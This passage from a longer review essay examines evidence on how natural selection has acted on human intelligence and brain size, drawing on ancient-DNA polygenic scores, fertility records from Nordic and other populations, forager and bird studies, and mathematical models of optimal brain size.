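A more troubling disagreement concerns body shape. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world. It didn't test cognitive traits, but it did test waist-to-hip ratio, for which Akbari and colleagues report a fall of 0.76 SD. Colbran and colleagues found instead that selection had kept women's waist-to-hip ratio stable everywhere, including in Europe. The two teams used different variants and statistics, so each could have detected something real. Still, when two careful methods give such different results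 for a trait that is easy to measure, we should be cautious about what either implies for intelligence.

Colbran and colleagues also consider it unresolved how accurately researchers can identify selection weaker than about 1% per generation on a single variant. Many of the individual cases that Akbari and colleagues report are this weak. Hawks, who argued in 2007 that human evolution had recently sped up, welcomes the new study as confirmation, but calls its use of polygenic scores "the most controversial aspect". He also notes that the main test assumes constant selection, so it can miss variants whose advantage changed over time.

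### What selection was favouring

Even a real rise in the intelligence score doesn't prove that selection favoured intelligence. There were no schools or intelligence tests in the Bronze Age, and the variants in the score also influence many other traits, any of which might have mattered more to selection. The Broad Institute's release *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* notes that the analysis can't show what made a variant beneficial when it first arose.

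Cognitive scores may have risen as a side effect of selection against storing body fat. The variants that lower body fat and the risk of type 2 diabetes overlap heavily with those that raise scores for intelligence, schooling and income. Akbari and colleagues suggest that storing fat helped hunter-gatherers survive food shortages but became harmful once people grew their own food. Selection for the cognitive traits could equally have reduced body fat as a side effect, and we can't tell which happened from ancient DNA alone.

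Reich speculates that the variants in the schooling score may influence whether people have many children early or fewer children later, with more resources for each. The score is strongly linked to the age at which women have their first child, and it fell in twentieth-century Iceland. When life is hard, people who have fewer children and provide well for them may leave more descendants, while larger families leave more in times of plenty. If he is right, a rising score might reflect patience more than intelligence.

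The researchers divided the genetic variants linked to schooling into a cognitive part and a non-cognitive part, to try to separate thinking from other things that keep people in school, such as persistence. Both parts showed signs of selection, and the difference between them was not significant. Reasoning ability may have been part of what selection favoured, but this result does not show that selection acted on it specifically.

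### No trend in brain volume

Akbari and colleagues also looked for a trend in the score for brain volume and found none in any of their three tests. If selection did favour better thinking, it apparently improved thinking without making heads bigger. This fits the evidence that most exceptional people have heads of fairly ordinary size, and makes it harder to argue that the birth canal limited intelligence as a whole.

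But brains could have grown slightly, as a by-product of selection for the schooling variants, without the tests showing a trend. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is 0.26. If that selection were the only cause of change, the brain-volume score should have risen by at most about 0.26 × 0.63, or 0.16 SD. The standard errors for the traits in the table are 0.10 to 0.13 SD, so the tests would probably have missed a rise that small. They do make a large change in brain volume unlikely. The results also don't support the idea that selection shrank European brains after the ice ages, although a weak score might have missed that too.

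Casten and colleagues offer a more specific link to childbirth. They studied short stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees but before they split from those of Neanderthals. Although these stretches make up less than 0.1% of the genome, variants in them explained about 4% of the differences in core language ability among 350 children, as much as the rest of the genetic score. The variants had no clear link with nonverbal IQ.

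The team then tracked both parts of the score in 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The part from the rest of the genome rose, in agreement with Akbari and colleagues, but the language-related part stayed flat for almost 19,000 years. Casten and colleagues suspect that difficult births kept it from rising, because the fast-changing stretches of DNA are active in the fetal brain and lie unusually often near variants linked to head size at birth. In a large study of American children, higher scores on this part were associated with better cognitive performance and more birth complications.

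If this is right, the birth canal limited one route to greater ability but left others open. Selection would have spread only those variants that raised ability without making birth more dangerous. The idea needs testing in a larger sample, because a finding from 350 children may not hold up. The analysis of birth complications also used whichever combination of measures fitted best, which tends to exaggerate the strength of a link.

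### How large the payoff could have been

The trend also gives a rough estimate of how much cognitive ability increased fitness. A polygenic score counts only inherited variants, so its heritability in the breeder's equation is one. A rise of 0.0021 SD per generation therefore means that people one SD above average on the score had about 0.2% more surviving children. One SD on the score corresponds to 0.23 SD of cognitive ability, so if the whole advantage came from ability, people one SD above average in ability had about 0.9% more surviving children. Between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when the score rose fastest, the figure would have been about 2.5%.

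These figures depend on the accuracy of the score. If Akbari and colleagues' score explains only half of the 5.2% of variation assumed here, the average return rises to 1.3%. If selection was acting on body fat or family size instead, the return on ability could have been close to zero. The estimate is also net of any harm the variants did, so the benefit of thinking better could have been larger.

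A return of around 1% per SD would fit the view that extra intelligence had a real but modest payoff for our ancestors, well below the 6% ceiling in the earlier worked example. Other results fit Shulman's claim that other traits were more urgent targets of selection than intelligence. The variants with the clearest evidence of selection were three to eight times as likely as comparable variants to affect the blood and immune system, but showed no clear excess for mental or behavioural traits. Reich warns that this comparison understates selection on mental traits, because their effects are spread over many more variants, but he too guesses that immunity took priority.

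The change in ability itself is much less certain than the return. The predicted gain of 2.5 IQ points counts only the scored variants. If selection favoured ability directly, it should also have spread helpful variants that the score misses. In that case, a return of 0.9% per SD and a heritability of 0.5 would have raised average ability by 1.6 SD, or 24 points, before subtracting the damage from new mutations. If selection favoured something else, the change could have been tiny, and the evidence can't narrow that range.

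Any selection on the scores may also have been specific to the period. In West Eurasia, people went from hunting to farming and then to crowded Bronze Age settlements within a few thousand years, and Reich thinks their biology was adjusting to these changes. The halt 2,000 years ago might mean they had reached a new equilibrium.

Akbari and colleagues give a reason to think that such strong selection had not been going on for long. If as many variants had been under equally strong and constant selection for tens of thousands of years, Europeans and East Asians would now differ completely at many places in the genome, but they do so at very few. About a third of the favoured variants are roughly ten times older than they would be if selection had favoured them at the present rate since they arose. Their advantage must have changed over time, so we can't assume that the trend of the past 10,000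 years also applied to the Pleistocene.

In 2016, Reich and others searched for a mutation that had spread to nearly everyone between 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, when beads and other signs of symbolic thought became common. They found no part of the genome where nearly all living people share an ancestor more recent than about 400,000 years ago. That counts against a single mutation that switched on modern thinking, but the search would not have detected small shifts in thousands of variants.

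## Intelligence and number of children in historical and living populations

Ancient DNA shows only indirectly whether intelligence helped people have more children, because the genetic scores used to measure it may have risen for some other reason. Where records list people's children, researchers can compare the number of children with test results or a proxy for them. Studies of living people have found both positive and negative relationships between intelligence and number of children.

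### The selection gradient

Biologists summarise such counts as a selection gradient, the change in number of children for each SD of a trait, divided by the average number for people born in the same year. If that average is two children, and people one SD taller have 0.1 more, the gradient for height is 0.1 ÷ 2, or 5%. The gradient is the S in the breeder's equation.

Hugh-Jones and Edwards (2024), in *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans*, note that for a polygenic score, the gradient is also the expected change in the average from one generation to the next, leaving aside new mutations. *The natural selection paper, part 1* points out that if people with higher scores have more children, the average score will rise whether or not the score is the cause.

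### Polygenic scores and conscription tests

Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, used a genealogical database that covers nearly everyone in Iceland. They calculated a polygenic score for years of schooling for 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, and counted how many of their children survived the first year. For each extra SD on the score, women had 0.084 fewer children (3.0% of their average of 2.84) and men had 0.054 fewer (2.0% of their average of 2.73).

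The average genetic score fell by about 0.01 SD per decade. Kong and colleagues estimate that selection is lowering IQ by 0.3 points per decade, if the genetic influences that the score misses are changing in the same way. Changes in people's circumstances raised test scores ten times as fast between 1932 and 1978, a trend known as the Flynn effect.

In *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States*, Beauchamp (2016) found selection in the same direction among Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953, amounting to a loss of about a month and a half of schooling per generation. Hugh-Jones and Edwards later used the same survey to study a score for cognitive performance itself. After correcting for noise in the score, they estimated a fall of 0.055 SD per generation, or about 0.6 IQ points. They call the IQ figure a guess. With only 8,827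 people, the fall in the score was not significant after correction for the 68 scores they examined.

The largest study of this kind is Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*. It compares 33 polygenic scores with the number of children born to 348,595 UK Biobank volunteers. Scores that predict higher earnings, more education and better health also predict fewer children, and the same was true of the volunteers' parents. When the researchers reweighted the volunteers to match the British population, the effects grew by 48% on average.

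The evidence from Sweden and Norway is more direct, because nearly every young man there took an intelligence test for military service. *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967* (Kolk and Barclay, 2019) linked the test scores of 779,146 men to birth registers. Men in the lowest of nine score groups, with IQs below 76, had 1.41 children on average, compared with 1.80 for all men and 1.87 to 1.89 for every group above the median.

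Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2023), in *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability*, found much the same in Norway. Among men observed to age 50, the average IQ score was about half a point higher when each man was counted once for every child he had than when all men were counted equally, a gradient of roughly 3%. The link between score and number of children stayed stable for men born between 1950 and 1981, a period in which the Norwegian welfare state expanded. This counts against the idea that welfare raises the relative fertility of less able men.

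| Population | What the researchers measured | Change in number of children per SD |
|---|---|---|
| Iceland, women | Polygenic score for schooling | −3.0% |
| Iceland, men | Polygenic score for schooling | −2.0% |
| United States, both sexes | Genetic score for cognitive performance, corrected for noise | −5.5% |
| Sweden, men | Intelligence test | +4% |
| Sweden, men compared with their brothers | Intelligence test | +8% |
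| Norway, men | Intelligence test | +3% |

The rows for Iceland and Scandinavia differ more than they appear to. In Iceland, a schooling score one SD higher goes with an IQ only 3.8 points higher, or a quarter of an SD. If ability entirely explained the lower fertility of high-scoring men, a full SD of ability would go with 8% fewer children, whereas in Sweden and Norway it goes with 3–4% more. The societies are similar, although many of the Icelanders were born earlier, so the schooling score probably affects fertility mostly through something other than intelligence.

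Kong and colleagues found that among women who left school after the compulsory ten years, those with higher scores still had fewer children, so time spent in education can't be the whole reason. They suggest that the score also reflects long-term planning and a willingness to wait for rewards. *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, a reply to the Norwegian paper, adds that such scores may reflect family background as well as the effects of genes, and that the tests favour abilities that schools develop. A falling score is therefore weak evidence that ability is falling.

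### Why the signs differ

Much of the negative gradient comes from when people have children. *Schizophrenia risk and reproductive success* reports genetic correlations in UK Biobank of 0.81 between schooling and age at first birth, and −0.35 between schooling and number of children. In Iceland, women with higher schooling scores had fewer children before age 30 and more after. Leaving out the 18% of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger removes the link between score and number of children.

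This fits Friedman's suggestion that intelligent people use contraception more, since many very early births are probably unplanned. But the Icelandic records don't show which births were planned, and the schooling score is a poor measure of intelligence.

Delaying parenthood can also matter when it doesn't change the number of children. Suppose every couple raises four children, so that each generation is twice the size of the last. Over 150 years, a family line that reproduces at 25 doubles six times and grows 64-fold, while one that reproduces at 30 doubles five times and grows 32-fold. If every couple has only one child, the slower line has the advantage because it halves five times instead of six. For this reason, Kolk and Barclay expect late parenthood to favour high scorers in countries where families are too small to replace the population.

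Researchers also get misleading results when they count children too early, because they miss late births. The highest-scoring Swedish fathers had their first child at 31 on average, and the lowest-scoring at 27.6. Before the age of 30, low-scoring men had twice as many children as the highest-scoring men, but by 45 the highest-scoring men had more. *Able but unwilling* (Yong and Kanazawa, 2025) starts from the premise that more intelligent men have fewer children, as most older studies found. Many of those studies used younger people or samples of schoolchildren that missed the least able, so the Nordic registers are better evidence. *Problems with studying directional natural selection in humans* (Mikhailova, 2023) warns of the opposite problem in samples of older people, which leave out parents who have died.

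Among men, higher scorers have more children mainly because fewer of them are childless. One Swedish man in five had no children, but the rate was about twice as high in the lowest-scoring group. In Norway, low-scoring men who already had two or more children were more likely than others to have another, but too few had large families to make up for the many who had no children. Kolk and Barclay think that high scorers have more resources and find partners more easily. *The Prospective Power of Personality Factors for Family Formation and Dissolution Processes* reports that personality ratings made at conscription also predict how many children Swedish men have, even when cognitive ability is held constant.

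Women's results are often the reverse of men's. Meitern and Hõrak (2025), in *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia*, found that women with only primary schooling had 0.4 more children than those with higher education. Among men born since the 1950s, the best educated had the most children. Registers miss some fathers, probably poorly educated ones more often, so they may exaggerate the difference between more and less educated men. But *Education, Gender, and Cohort Fertility in the Nordic Countries* also finds that the least educated men had the fewest children in every country and period it covers.

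Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain such differences with a model from economics. Raising a child takes a share b of a parent's working time. If the parent's wage is W, the child costs bW in lost income, and the loss hurts more if the parent needs the money. With a for how much the parent wants a child and u′(Y) for how much a little more money matters at income Y:

value of another child = a − bW × u′(Y)

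Doubling the wage also doubles the income lost by having a child, but each pound then matters less. If a pound matters 60% as much as before, the sacrifice is 1.2 times as large, and people want fewer children. If it matters only 40% as much, the sacrifice is 0.8 times as large, and they want more. If mothers give up more working time than fathers, b is larger for women, which would help explain why their gradients are more negative.

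The model predicts stronger selection among people who are poor or raising children alone. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found this pattern in Britain, where the gradients also reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. In the American data, the prediction held for income and marriage but not for education.

The Nordic tests cover only men, so nobody knows the overall gradient for measured intelligence in Sweden or Norway. A gradient of −3% among women would cancel one of +3% among men. Selection on brain size may also act in opposite directions in the two sexes. *Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* proposes that selection on schooling partly explains why selection now favours smaller skulls in women and larger ones in men.

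### The return on being cleverer than average

A single gradient averages over the whole range of ability, but the argument about AI concerns gains beyond the ordinary human level. Kolk and Barclay's data allow a rough estimate for part of that range. When they compared brothers, which removes much of the influence of family background, men in the lowest group had 0.56 fewer children than men of average ability, and men in the highest group, with IQs above 126, had 0.09 more. Both groups are about two SD from the average, so each additional SD of ability went with about 15% more children below the average but only 2–3% more above it. Without the comparison between brothers, the increase above the average was close to zero.

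Illness and disability probably explain some of the steep part, since they can lower test scores and also make it harder to find a partner. The 2% of men who attended the examination but didn't take the test, most likely because of disabilities, had only one child on average. In the flat part, men much cleverer than average had hardly any more children than men of average intelligence, even though Sweden gives able people long educations and well-paid work, and its industries depend on engineers and scientists.

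Some benefits that go with a high score add little to fitness. In Iceland, each SD on the schooling score raised the odds of surviving the study's follow-up period by about 8%, but most of the deaths were among people born before 1940, who had already had their children. Kong and colleagues also describe a variant on chromosome 17 that goes with less schooling, a smaller braincase and more children. They picked it from 120 variants, and its link with number of children is weak enough to be due to chance.

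These results support the view that reproductive success is the wrong measure of what intelligence can do. In a modern society, greater intelligence can add almost nothing to reproductive success, or even reduce it, while intelligent people's work is valuable to everyone else. We can't infer that the gap between the reproductive and social benefits of intelligence was as large in the Pleistocene, when there was no reliable contraception or formal schooling to delay births, and many children died young.

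### Wealth before industrialization

Records from before the nineteenth century contain no intelligence tests, but they do show wealth. *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, a review, describes about 15,000 wills left by English men from the sixteenth to the twentieth century. The wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest, probably because fewer of their children died and they found wives more easily. Records from other countries also show that higher incomes went with higher fertility before industrialization, and generally with lower fertility afterward.

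To estimate from this how much intelligence affected fertility, we have to guess how strongly ability correlated with wealth. Suppose the comparison is between the richest and poorest fifths, who are about 2.8 SD apart in wealth. A twofold difference in offspring then means a gradient of about 24% per SD of wealth. If ability affected fertility only through wealth, the gradient per SD of ability was about 7% for a correlation of 0.3, or 2.4% for a correlation of 0.1. The lower figure may be more accurate, because sons inherited land and titles whether or not they were clever.

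The ancient DNA supports a low figure. A 7% gradient lasting many centuries should have raised the polygenic scores for intelligence noticeably, but Akbari and colleagues found no sign of selection on them in the past 2,000 years. Their finding is compatible with the pattern in the English wills if wealth had little to do with ability, or if that pattern was confined to certain places and centuries.

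The link between men's status and number of children seems to have changed direction twice in Scandinavia. Kolk and Barclay suggest that it became negative because high-status families were the first to want few children, and became positive again when everyone else wanted few children too. These changes within two centuries are a good reason not to assume that any modern link also held in the ice ages.

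### Hunters and their children

Living foragers are a closer guide to the Pleistocene, but an imperfect one, because they trade with farmers and often live on land that farmers didn't want. In 2004 the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith compared five societies, including the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania. In all five, better hunters had more children than other men of their age. They may have fed their families better or attracted more partners. Or they may just have been healthier or stronger, in which case their hunting skill was not the cause.

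In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi pooled 46 studies of 33 nonindustrial societies. They counted hunting ability, strength, wealth and political influence as forms of status, and found an average correlation of 0.19 between a man's status and his reproductive success. The link was about as strong among foragers as among farmers and herders.

A rough conversion puts this correlation on the same scale as the other figures. If the SD of men's number of children is two-thirds of the average, a correlation of 0.19 between status and number of children means about 13% more children per SD of status. If status has a correlation of 0.3 with cognitive ability, men have about 4% more children per SD of ability. High-status men may have more children partly because they marry women who would otherwise have had children with someone else, so the effect for women could be much smaller.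 If it were zero, the average for both sexes would be about 2%.

This is in the same range as the estimates from ancient DNA, and below the 6% ceiling from the worked example on hips and food. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because the 0.3 is a guess. A skilled hunter needs to read tracks and predict what animals will do, but also needs eyesight, stamina and decades of practice. We would get a far better estimate by giving foragers tests that suit their way of life and following their families for a generation.

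### Memory and survival in wild birds

Biologists can test wild animals' thinking directly and then see which ones survive. Mountain chickadees, small birds of western North America, hide thousands of seeds in autumn and have to find them again in winter. In California's Sierra Nevada, Vladimir Pravosudov and his collaborators fitted chickadees with electronic tags and set up groups of feeders, each opening only for certain birds. They measured each bird's spatial memory by counting how many wrong feeders it tried before the right one.

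In 2019 the team reported that young birds with better spatial memory were more likely to survive their first winter. In 2024 they reported that, among 227 birds they had followed for life, those with better spatial memory lived longer. Chickadees higher in the mountains, where winters are harsher, also have better spatial memory than those lower down, and more neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain used for such memories. Memory seems to have improved most where it saves the most lives, as we would expect if its benefits have to outweigh its drawbacks.

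Finding seeds is a specialised skill, however, so a high return on it is weak evidence about the return on general intelligence. Solving an unfamiliar problem is a closer comparison. In 2012 a team led by Ella Cole briefly took 468 wild great tits into captivity, gave them a puzzle with a food reward, and followed their breeding after release. Females that solved the puzzle laid more eggs and seemed to find food more efficiently, but solvers also abandoned their nests more often. The two effects largely cancelled out, so there was little or no selection for better problem-solving.

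## Models that calculate the best brain size

Some biologists use mathematical models to study why the human brain stopped at about 1.3 kilograms instead of one or two. Birth records can't explain this, though they can show roughly how intelligence affected the number of children people had. The biologists estimate what brain tissue consumes and how it helps its owner, calculate which brain size would lead to the most descendants, and compare the result with real brains. If the best size in a model matches ours, the equations show what limits brain size in that model.

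Most of these models give only the conditions under which brains get bigger. *A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) describes one that calculates brain size in kilograms, because it starts from measurements of how much energy each tissue uses. Later articles call it "the brain model".

### From food to brain and back

The brain model follows a female from birth to menopause. Her body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age she first uses energy to maintain the tissue she already has, and the rest goes into growth. Her genes set how much of this surplus each tissue gets, so her brain grows at a rate of:

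brain's share × (energy used at rest − upkeep of all tissue) ÷ energy needed to build a kilogram of brain

The brain uses half its energy to learn and remember skills for getting food. More skill brings in more food, which supports all three tissues. A female's number of offspring depends on her reproductive tissue, which in the model means ovarian follicles nearly ready to release an egg. Selection favours the growth schedule that produces the most offspring over a lifetime. If a female grows too little brain, she goes hungry later. Growing too much uses food and years that she could have used to grow follicles.

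González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, puts the energy needed to maintain brain tissue at 313 megajoules per kilogram per year, about ten times the 30 megajoules for other body tissue. At these rates, a 1.3-kilogram brain needs 407 megajoules a year, or about 270 kilocalories a day. Another 50 kilograms of body tissue needs about 980 kilocalories a day, so the brain uses 21% of the total, in line with the usual figure of one-fifth.

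The model takes the size of a newborn's brain from human data and doesn't include any limit set by the birth canal. If the brain in the model still stops growing at human size, energy and falling benefits must be enough to stop it. That result shows that our brain size can be explained without the pelvis, though it doesn't prove that the pelvis was irrelevant in real life.

In the 2017 version, females found their own food, with some early help from their mothers. The best adult brain weighed 1.02 kilograms under one assumption about learning and 1.53 under another, compared with 1.31 in real women. Females in the model matured at about ten, as real girls do, but their brains only began to grow at around age two, when a real child's brain has already done much of its growth.

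In the model, brains grew largest when food was fairly hard to get. When it was easy to get, a little skill was enough. When it was too hard, a female could not get enough food with any brain she could sustain, so selection favoured breeding early with almost no brain. Once skills were effective enough, making them more effective also shrank the brain, because less skill was then needed. The same applies to Yudkowsky's hunter, who gains nothing by outwitting a deer more thoroughly.

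Increasing the energy that memory uses led to larger brains with less skill, because each skill then needed more tissue to support it. A larger brain can therefore go with less ability, even in a model where brain tissue produces skill.

### Partners and rivals

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) added other people to the model. A female could now get food in four ways: alone against nature, with a partner against nature, in competition with another individual, or with a partner against another pair. They tried every mixture of the four and looked for those that produced the adult brain and body sizes of each human species.

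The mix of challenges that best matched *Homo sapiens* was 60% solitary, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with almost no competition between individuals. This mix produced a brain of 1.28 kilograms. Cooperation made brains smaller in the model because a female could rely on her partner's skill instead of feeding a larger brain of her own. The best match for Neanderthals had only 20% cooperation and produced a larger brain.

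These results contradict a popular theory that human brains grew in a social arms race, with each person needing more intelligence to outwit increasingly intelligent rivals. In the model, the chance of winning a contest is:

own ability ÷ (own ability + rival's ability)

A female who is cleverer than her rivals wins more than half the time. Her descendants inherit the advantage and spread until everyone is equally clever and wins half the time again. Everyone then has a larger brain to feed but no more food than before. In model runs where competition was common, brain size often rose and fell repeatedly or collapsed, after which females bred early and barely grew. In some runs with less severe competition, brain size settled at a large value, but bodies were smaller than ours.

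An arms race might have made brains grow even if the value of thinking fell steeply. The model suggests this is less likely when the competition is over food, because the race reduces the energy available to sustain it.

### Weakly and strongly diminishing returns

In González-Forero and Gardner's model, the most important condition for a human-sized brain was that the returns to learning diminished only weakly. The model produced brains and bodies like ours only when a young female who already had some skill could keep getting noticeably better at finding food by learning more.

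For challenges faced alone, the model calculates the energy a female gets as a fraction of the most that a body of her size could use. With weakly diminishing returns, the fraction is:

e^(0.6 × skill) ÷ (e^(0.6 × skill) + 1.15)

Skill is measured in terabytes, a unit that comes from an estimate of how much energy the brain needs to store information. A human adult in the model has about four. Leaving out the mother's help, the formula gives:

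| Skill | Energy obtained, as a share of the maximum | Gain from the last terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0 TB | 47% | – |
| 1 TB | 61% | +15 points |
| 2 TB | 74% | +13 points |
| 3 TB | 84% | +10 points |
| 4 TB | 91% | +7 points |
| 5 TB | 95% | +4 points |
| 6 TB | 97% | +2 points |

Even these "weak" returns diminish a good deal. When returns diminish strongly, further learning soon brings in hardly any extra food, and the best brain for a solitary forager weighs about a kilogram, similar to a late *Homo erectus* brain.

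Cumulative culture could explain why the returns diminished only weakly for our ancestors. A child who has to discover everything alone soon runs out of useful things to find, but one surrounded by experienced adults can go on to learn how to harden a spear in a fire or which plants are poisonous until soaked. The best matches for *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* had strongly diminishing returns, while those for *Homo heidelbergensis*, Neanderthals and our own species had weakly diminishing ones. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles point out that, judging from stone tools, cumulative culture seems to have emerged in roughly the same period as this switch.

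Culture is only an interpretation, though. The equations don't include teaching or copying, and González-Forero and Gardner chose the type of returns for each species by seeing which gave the right brain size. If the interpretation is right, the value of a slightly larger brain depended on how much other people knew, so the same increase could have been a waste of food for an early hominin but worthwhile for a later one.

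The formula can also be used to roughly check the claim that brains had reached the size where more tissue brought in barely enough energy to cover what it used. In the model, adult skill is proportional to brain size, so a brain 10% larger holds another 0.4 terabytes. The added skill raises the energy obtained from 90.6% to 92.4% of the maximum, a gain of 2%. The larger brain also raises the body's energy use by 2%. The two increases are about equal, as expected near the best size, but the calculation leaves out the energy and time needed to grow the extra tissue.

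However, much of this result comes from assumptions. The model caps the energy that skill can bring in, so a perfect forager would get only 10% more than an ordinary human adult. Nobody has measured such a cap. González-Forero and colleagues took the formula from the theory of contests and acknowledge that it isn't yet based on data about foraging. Because the formula assumes that greater intelligence would have brought our ancestors little further benefit, the model can't show that this was true.

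The model is based on the assumption that a brain twice as large supports twice as much skill, with no allowance for longer wiring or slower signals. If increases in brain size add less and less thinking ability, growth should stop sooner than it does in the model.

González-Forero and Gardner's model suggests that the brain's energy needs reduce the best brain size gradually rather than setting a fixed limit. When they raised the energy needed to maintain brain tissue by 19%, from 310 to 370 megajoules per kilogram, the best brain size for a solitary forager fell by 17%, from 1.54 to 1.28 kilograms.

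### Brain growth as a by-product

The early versions of the model calculated the best growth schedule directly. In 2024, González-Forero instead simulated evolution one mutation at a time, starting from ancestors like australopiths. When their conditions changed to those that suit *Homo sapiens*, adult brain mass in the simulation evolved from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms.

This version also separates direct selection on a trait from selection that acts on it through other traits. Brain size turned out to be under no direct selection. The number of offspring depends directly only on follicles, and larger brains evolved because mutations that enlarged the brain also tended to give females more follicles later in life. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles conclude that in the model the human brain is a "spandrel", a by-product of selection for something else.

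This is less radical than it sounds, because the mutations increased both brain size and the number of follicles largely by way of food. A larger brain brought in more food, which was used to produce follicles. Most people would call that selection for a useful brain. The model also assumes that skill has no effect on survival. If it did, there would be direct selection for skill.

In the dispute about marginal returns, the argument for a modest payoff assumes that selection can adjust brain size until a little more tissue does as much harm as good. In the model, however, genes set how much energy goes to each tissue at each age, and brain size is one of the results. Evolution stops when no change in these shares would increase the number of offspring, and at that point the brain need not be at its best size.

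Suppose a slightly smaller brain at age 30 would be an advantage. A mutation can produce it only by reducing the brain's energy supply earlier, perhaps at age five. The child then learns less and gets less food for years, and so grows fewer follicles. This harm outweighs the benefit of the smaller brain.

At the end of the simulated history, slightly smaller brains would raise fitness but don't evolve. More skill would also raise fitness. So a stable brain size doesn't show that the fitness gained from a little more brain tissue equals the fitness lost. And even if more tissue would bring no net gain, better thinking could still have raised fitness.

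In this model, the mismatch for brain size is slight, so inferring the marginal value from the final size would cause only a small error. The mismatch could be larger in real animals, whose development is much more complicated, and fossils can't show how large it is.

The outcome also depends on where evolution starts. Under the conditions that suit *Homo sapiens*, a lineage with large-bodied ancestors evolved a human-sized brain, while one with small-bodied ancestors lost its brain almost entirely. Both had stopped changing, so a stable brain size is not necessarily the best one possible for a species' conditions. When all the challenges were solitary, the lineage with small-bodied ancestors also evolved a large brain.

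### How well the model fits

In an independent commentary, *Sizing up human brain evolution*, McElreath (2018) praises the approach for making precise predictions that are easy to falsify. But McElreath notes that it leaves out culture, that some results are sensitive to exactly how skill translates into reproductive success, and that there are few data on how fast people's skills grow with age.

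The close matches to adult brain and body size are less impressive than they look, because González-Forero and Gardner could adjust the mixture of challenges, the type of returns to learning and the way partners combined their skills for each species to match just two numbers. They had also tuned several other values by hand to make growth in the model resemble that of real girls. Even with this freedom, the model did worse for *Australopithecus afarensis* and for two small-brained species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*.

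Reproducing how brains changed over time is a harder test for the model, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles report mixed results. Brains in the model reach the sizes of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals much earlier than they do in the fossil record. The simulated brain of *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles. The simulated brain of *Homo sapiens* shrinks near the end, as real ones seem to have done, but it loses only about 20 grams, and it does so about 180,000 years ago, long before the decline that skulls suggest.

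One proposal is to run many versions of the model and keep those that best match both the fossils and the way children grow. When each run took about three days, the hundreds of thousands of runs needed would have taken some 800 years. A run now takes about four minutes, which brings the total down to months.

Some of the model's predictions need new data to test them. The model predicts that a child's brain grows in spurts, with a small one before adolescence. Published growth curves are smooth, but researchers fitted them to data from many children together and assumed a smooth shape. Repeated brain scans of individual children would be a fairer test. The model also implies that working with others made up 40% of the effort that *Homo sapiens* put into getting food, but only 20% for Neanderthals. There are no measurements to check these figures against.

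To support the by-product idea, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles cite studies showing that many of the same genes are active in the brain and the testis, and that genes linked to skull shape are unusually active in the female reproductive system. This is weak evidence, since most genes do several jobs. Stronger evidence would be a finding that variants that enlarge the brain also raise fertility late in life among foragers.

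### An arms race for mates

An arms race did produce large brains in an earlier model, where the competition was for mates instead of food. In *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, Gavrilets and Vose (2006) simulated small groups in which males invent tricks for outcompeting one another and copy each other's tricks. How easily a male learns and how many tricks his brain can hold both evolve.

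Nothing much happened for thousands of generations, because each trait is useless without the other. Once both appeared together, they increased rapidly and then levelled off. Gavrilets and Vose attribute the levelling off to the drawbacks of large brains, which they represent as a lower chance of surviving to adulthood:

survival = e^(−½ × [(learning ability ÷ 2)² + (capacity ÷ 2)²])

Learning ability and capacity both run from zero to one, the highest value the program allows. Learning ability settled at a middling level, where better learning reduced survival as much as it improved mating success, but capacity rose to its maximum or close to it. In one set of runs with room for 64 tricks, capacity averaged 57 tricks when a male who won every contest could mate with 20 females, and 47.5 when he could mate with five.

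In Gavrilets and Vose's model, even the maximum capacity reduces survival by only 12%. The reduction depends on capacity as a fraction of the maximum, so with a higher maximum, each extra trick would also reduce survival by less. Where capacity stopped increasing therefore depended heavily on the maximum they chose in advance.

The race could continue because females gave birth at the same rate however clever the males became, so larger brains didn't reduce what the males were competing for. In the brain model, every female feeds her brain from the same food that she turns into offspring, so an arms race soon exhausts her. Real hominins competed for both mates and food. The smaller the effect of large brains on the food supply, the further such a race could have gone.

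### Helpless babies and the birth canal

*Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) models a feedback loop in which large brains require early births and helpless babies require clever parents. The paper's equations support the physical-limits position less strongly than the loop itself appears to.

A baby in the model probably dies at birth if its head has a radius of more than 5.5 centimetres. After birth, its chance of surviving childhood is:

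e^(−0.4 × months until maturity ÷ parents' intelligence)

Maturity here means that the head has reached 99% of its adult size. If intelligence is proportional to head size, one can work out the best time of birth for heads of any size:

| Adult head radius | Best time of birth, after conception | Babies that survive to maturity |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 cm (typical human) | 8 months | 55% |
| 16.8 cm | 6.5 months | 72% |
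| 33.6 cm | 5.5 months | 84% |

In the model, the fixed limit on newborn head size never stops adult heads from evolving to be larger, because babies can always be born a little earlier. Each doubling of head size improves survival less than the one before, since survival can't exceed 100%, but a larger head is never a disadvantage. Brains in the model need no food, and a baby born after five and a half months survives as well as its parents' intelligence allows, though in reality it would almost certainly have died.

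Piantadosi and Kidd say that the runaway growth they describe is subject to other physical and ecological limits. Their model helps to explain how larger brains might have led to still larger ones, but not why the growth stopped. In their simulations, runaway growth occurred only in populations that already had large heads and early births, while the others evolved smaller heads and later births.

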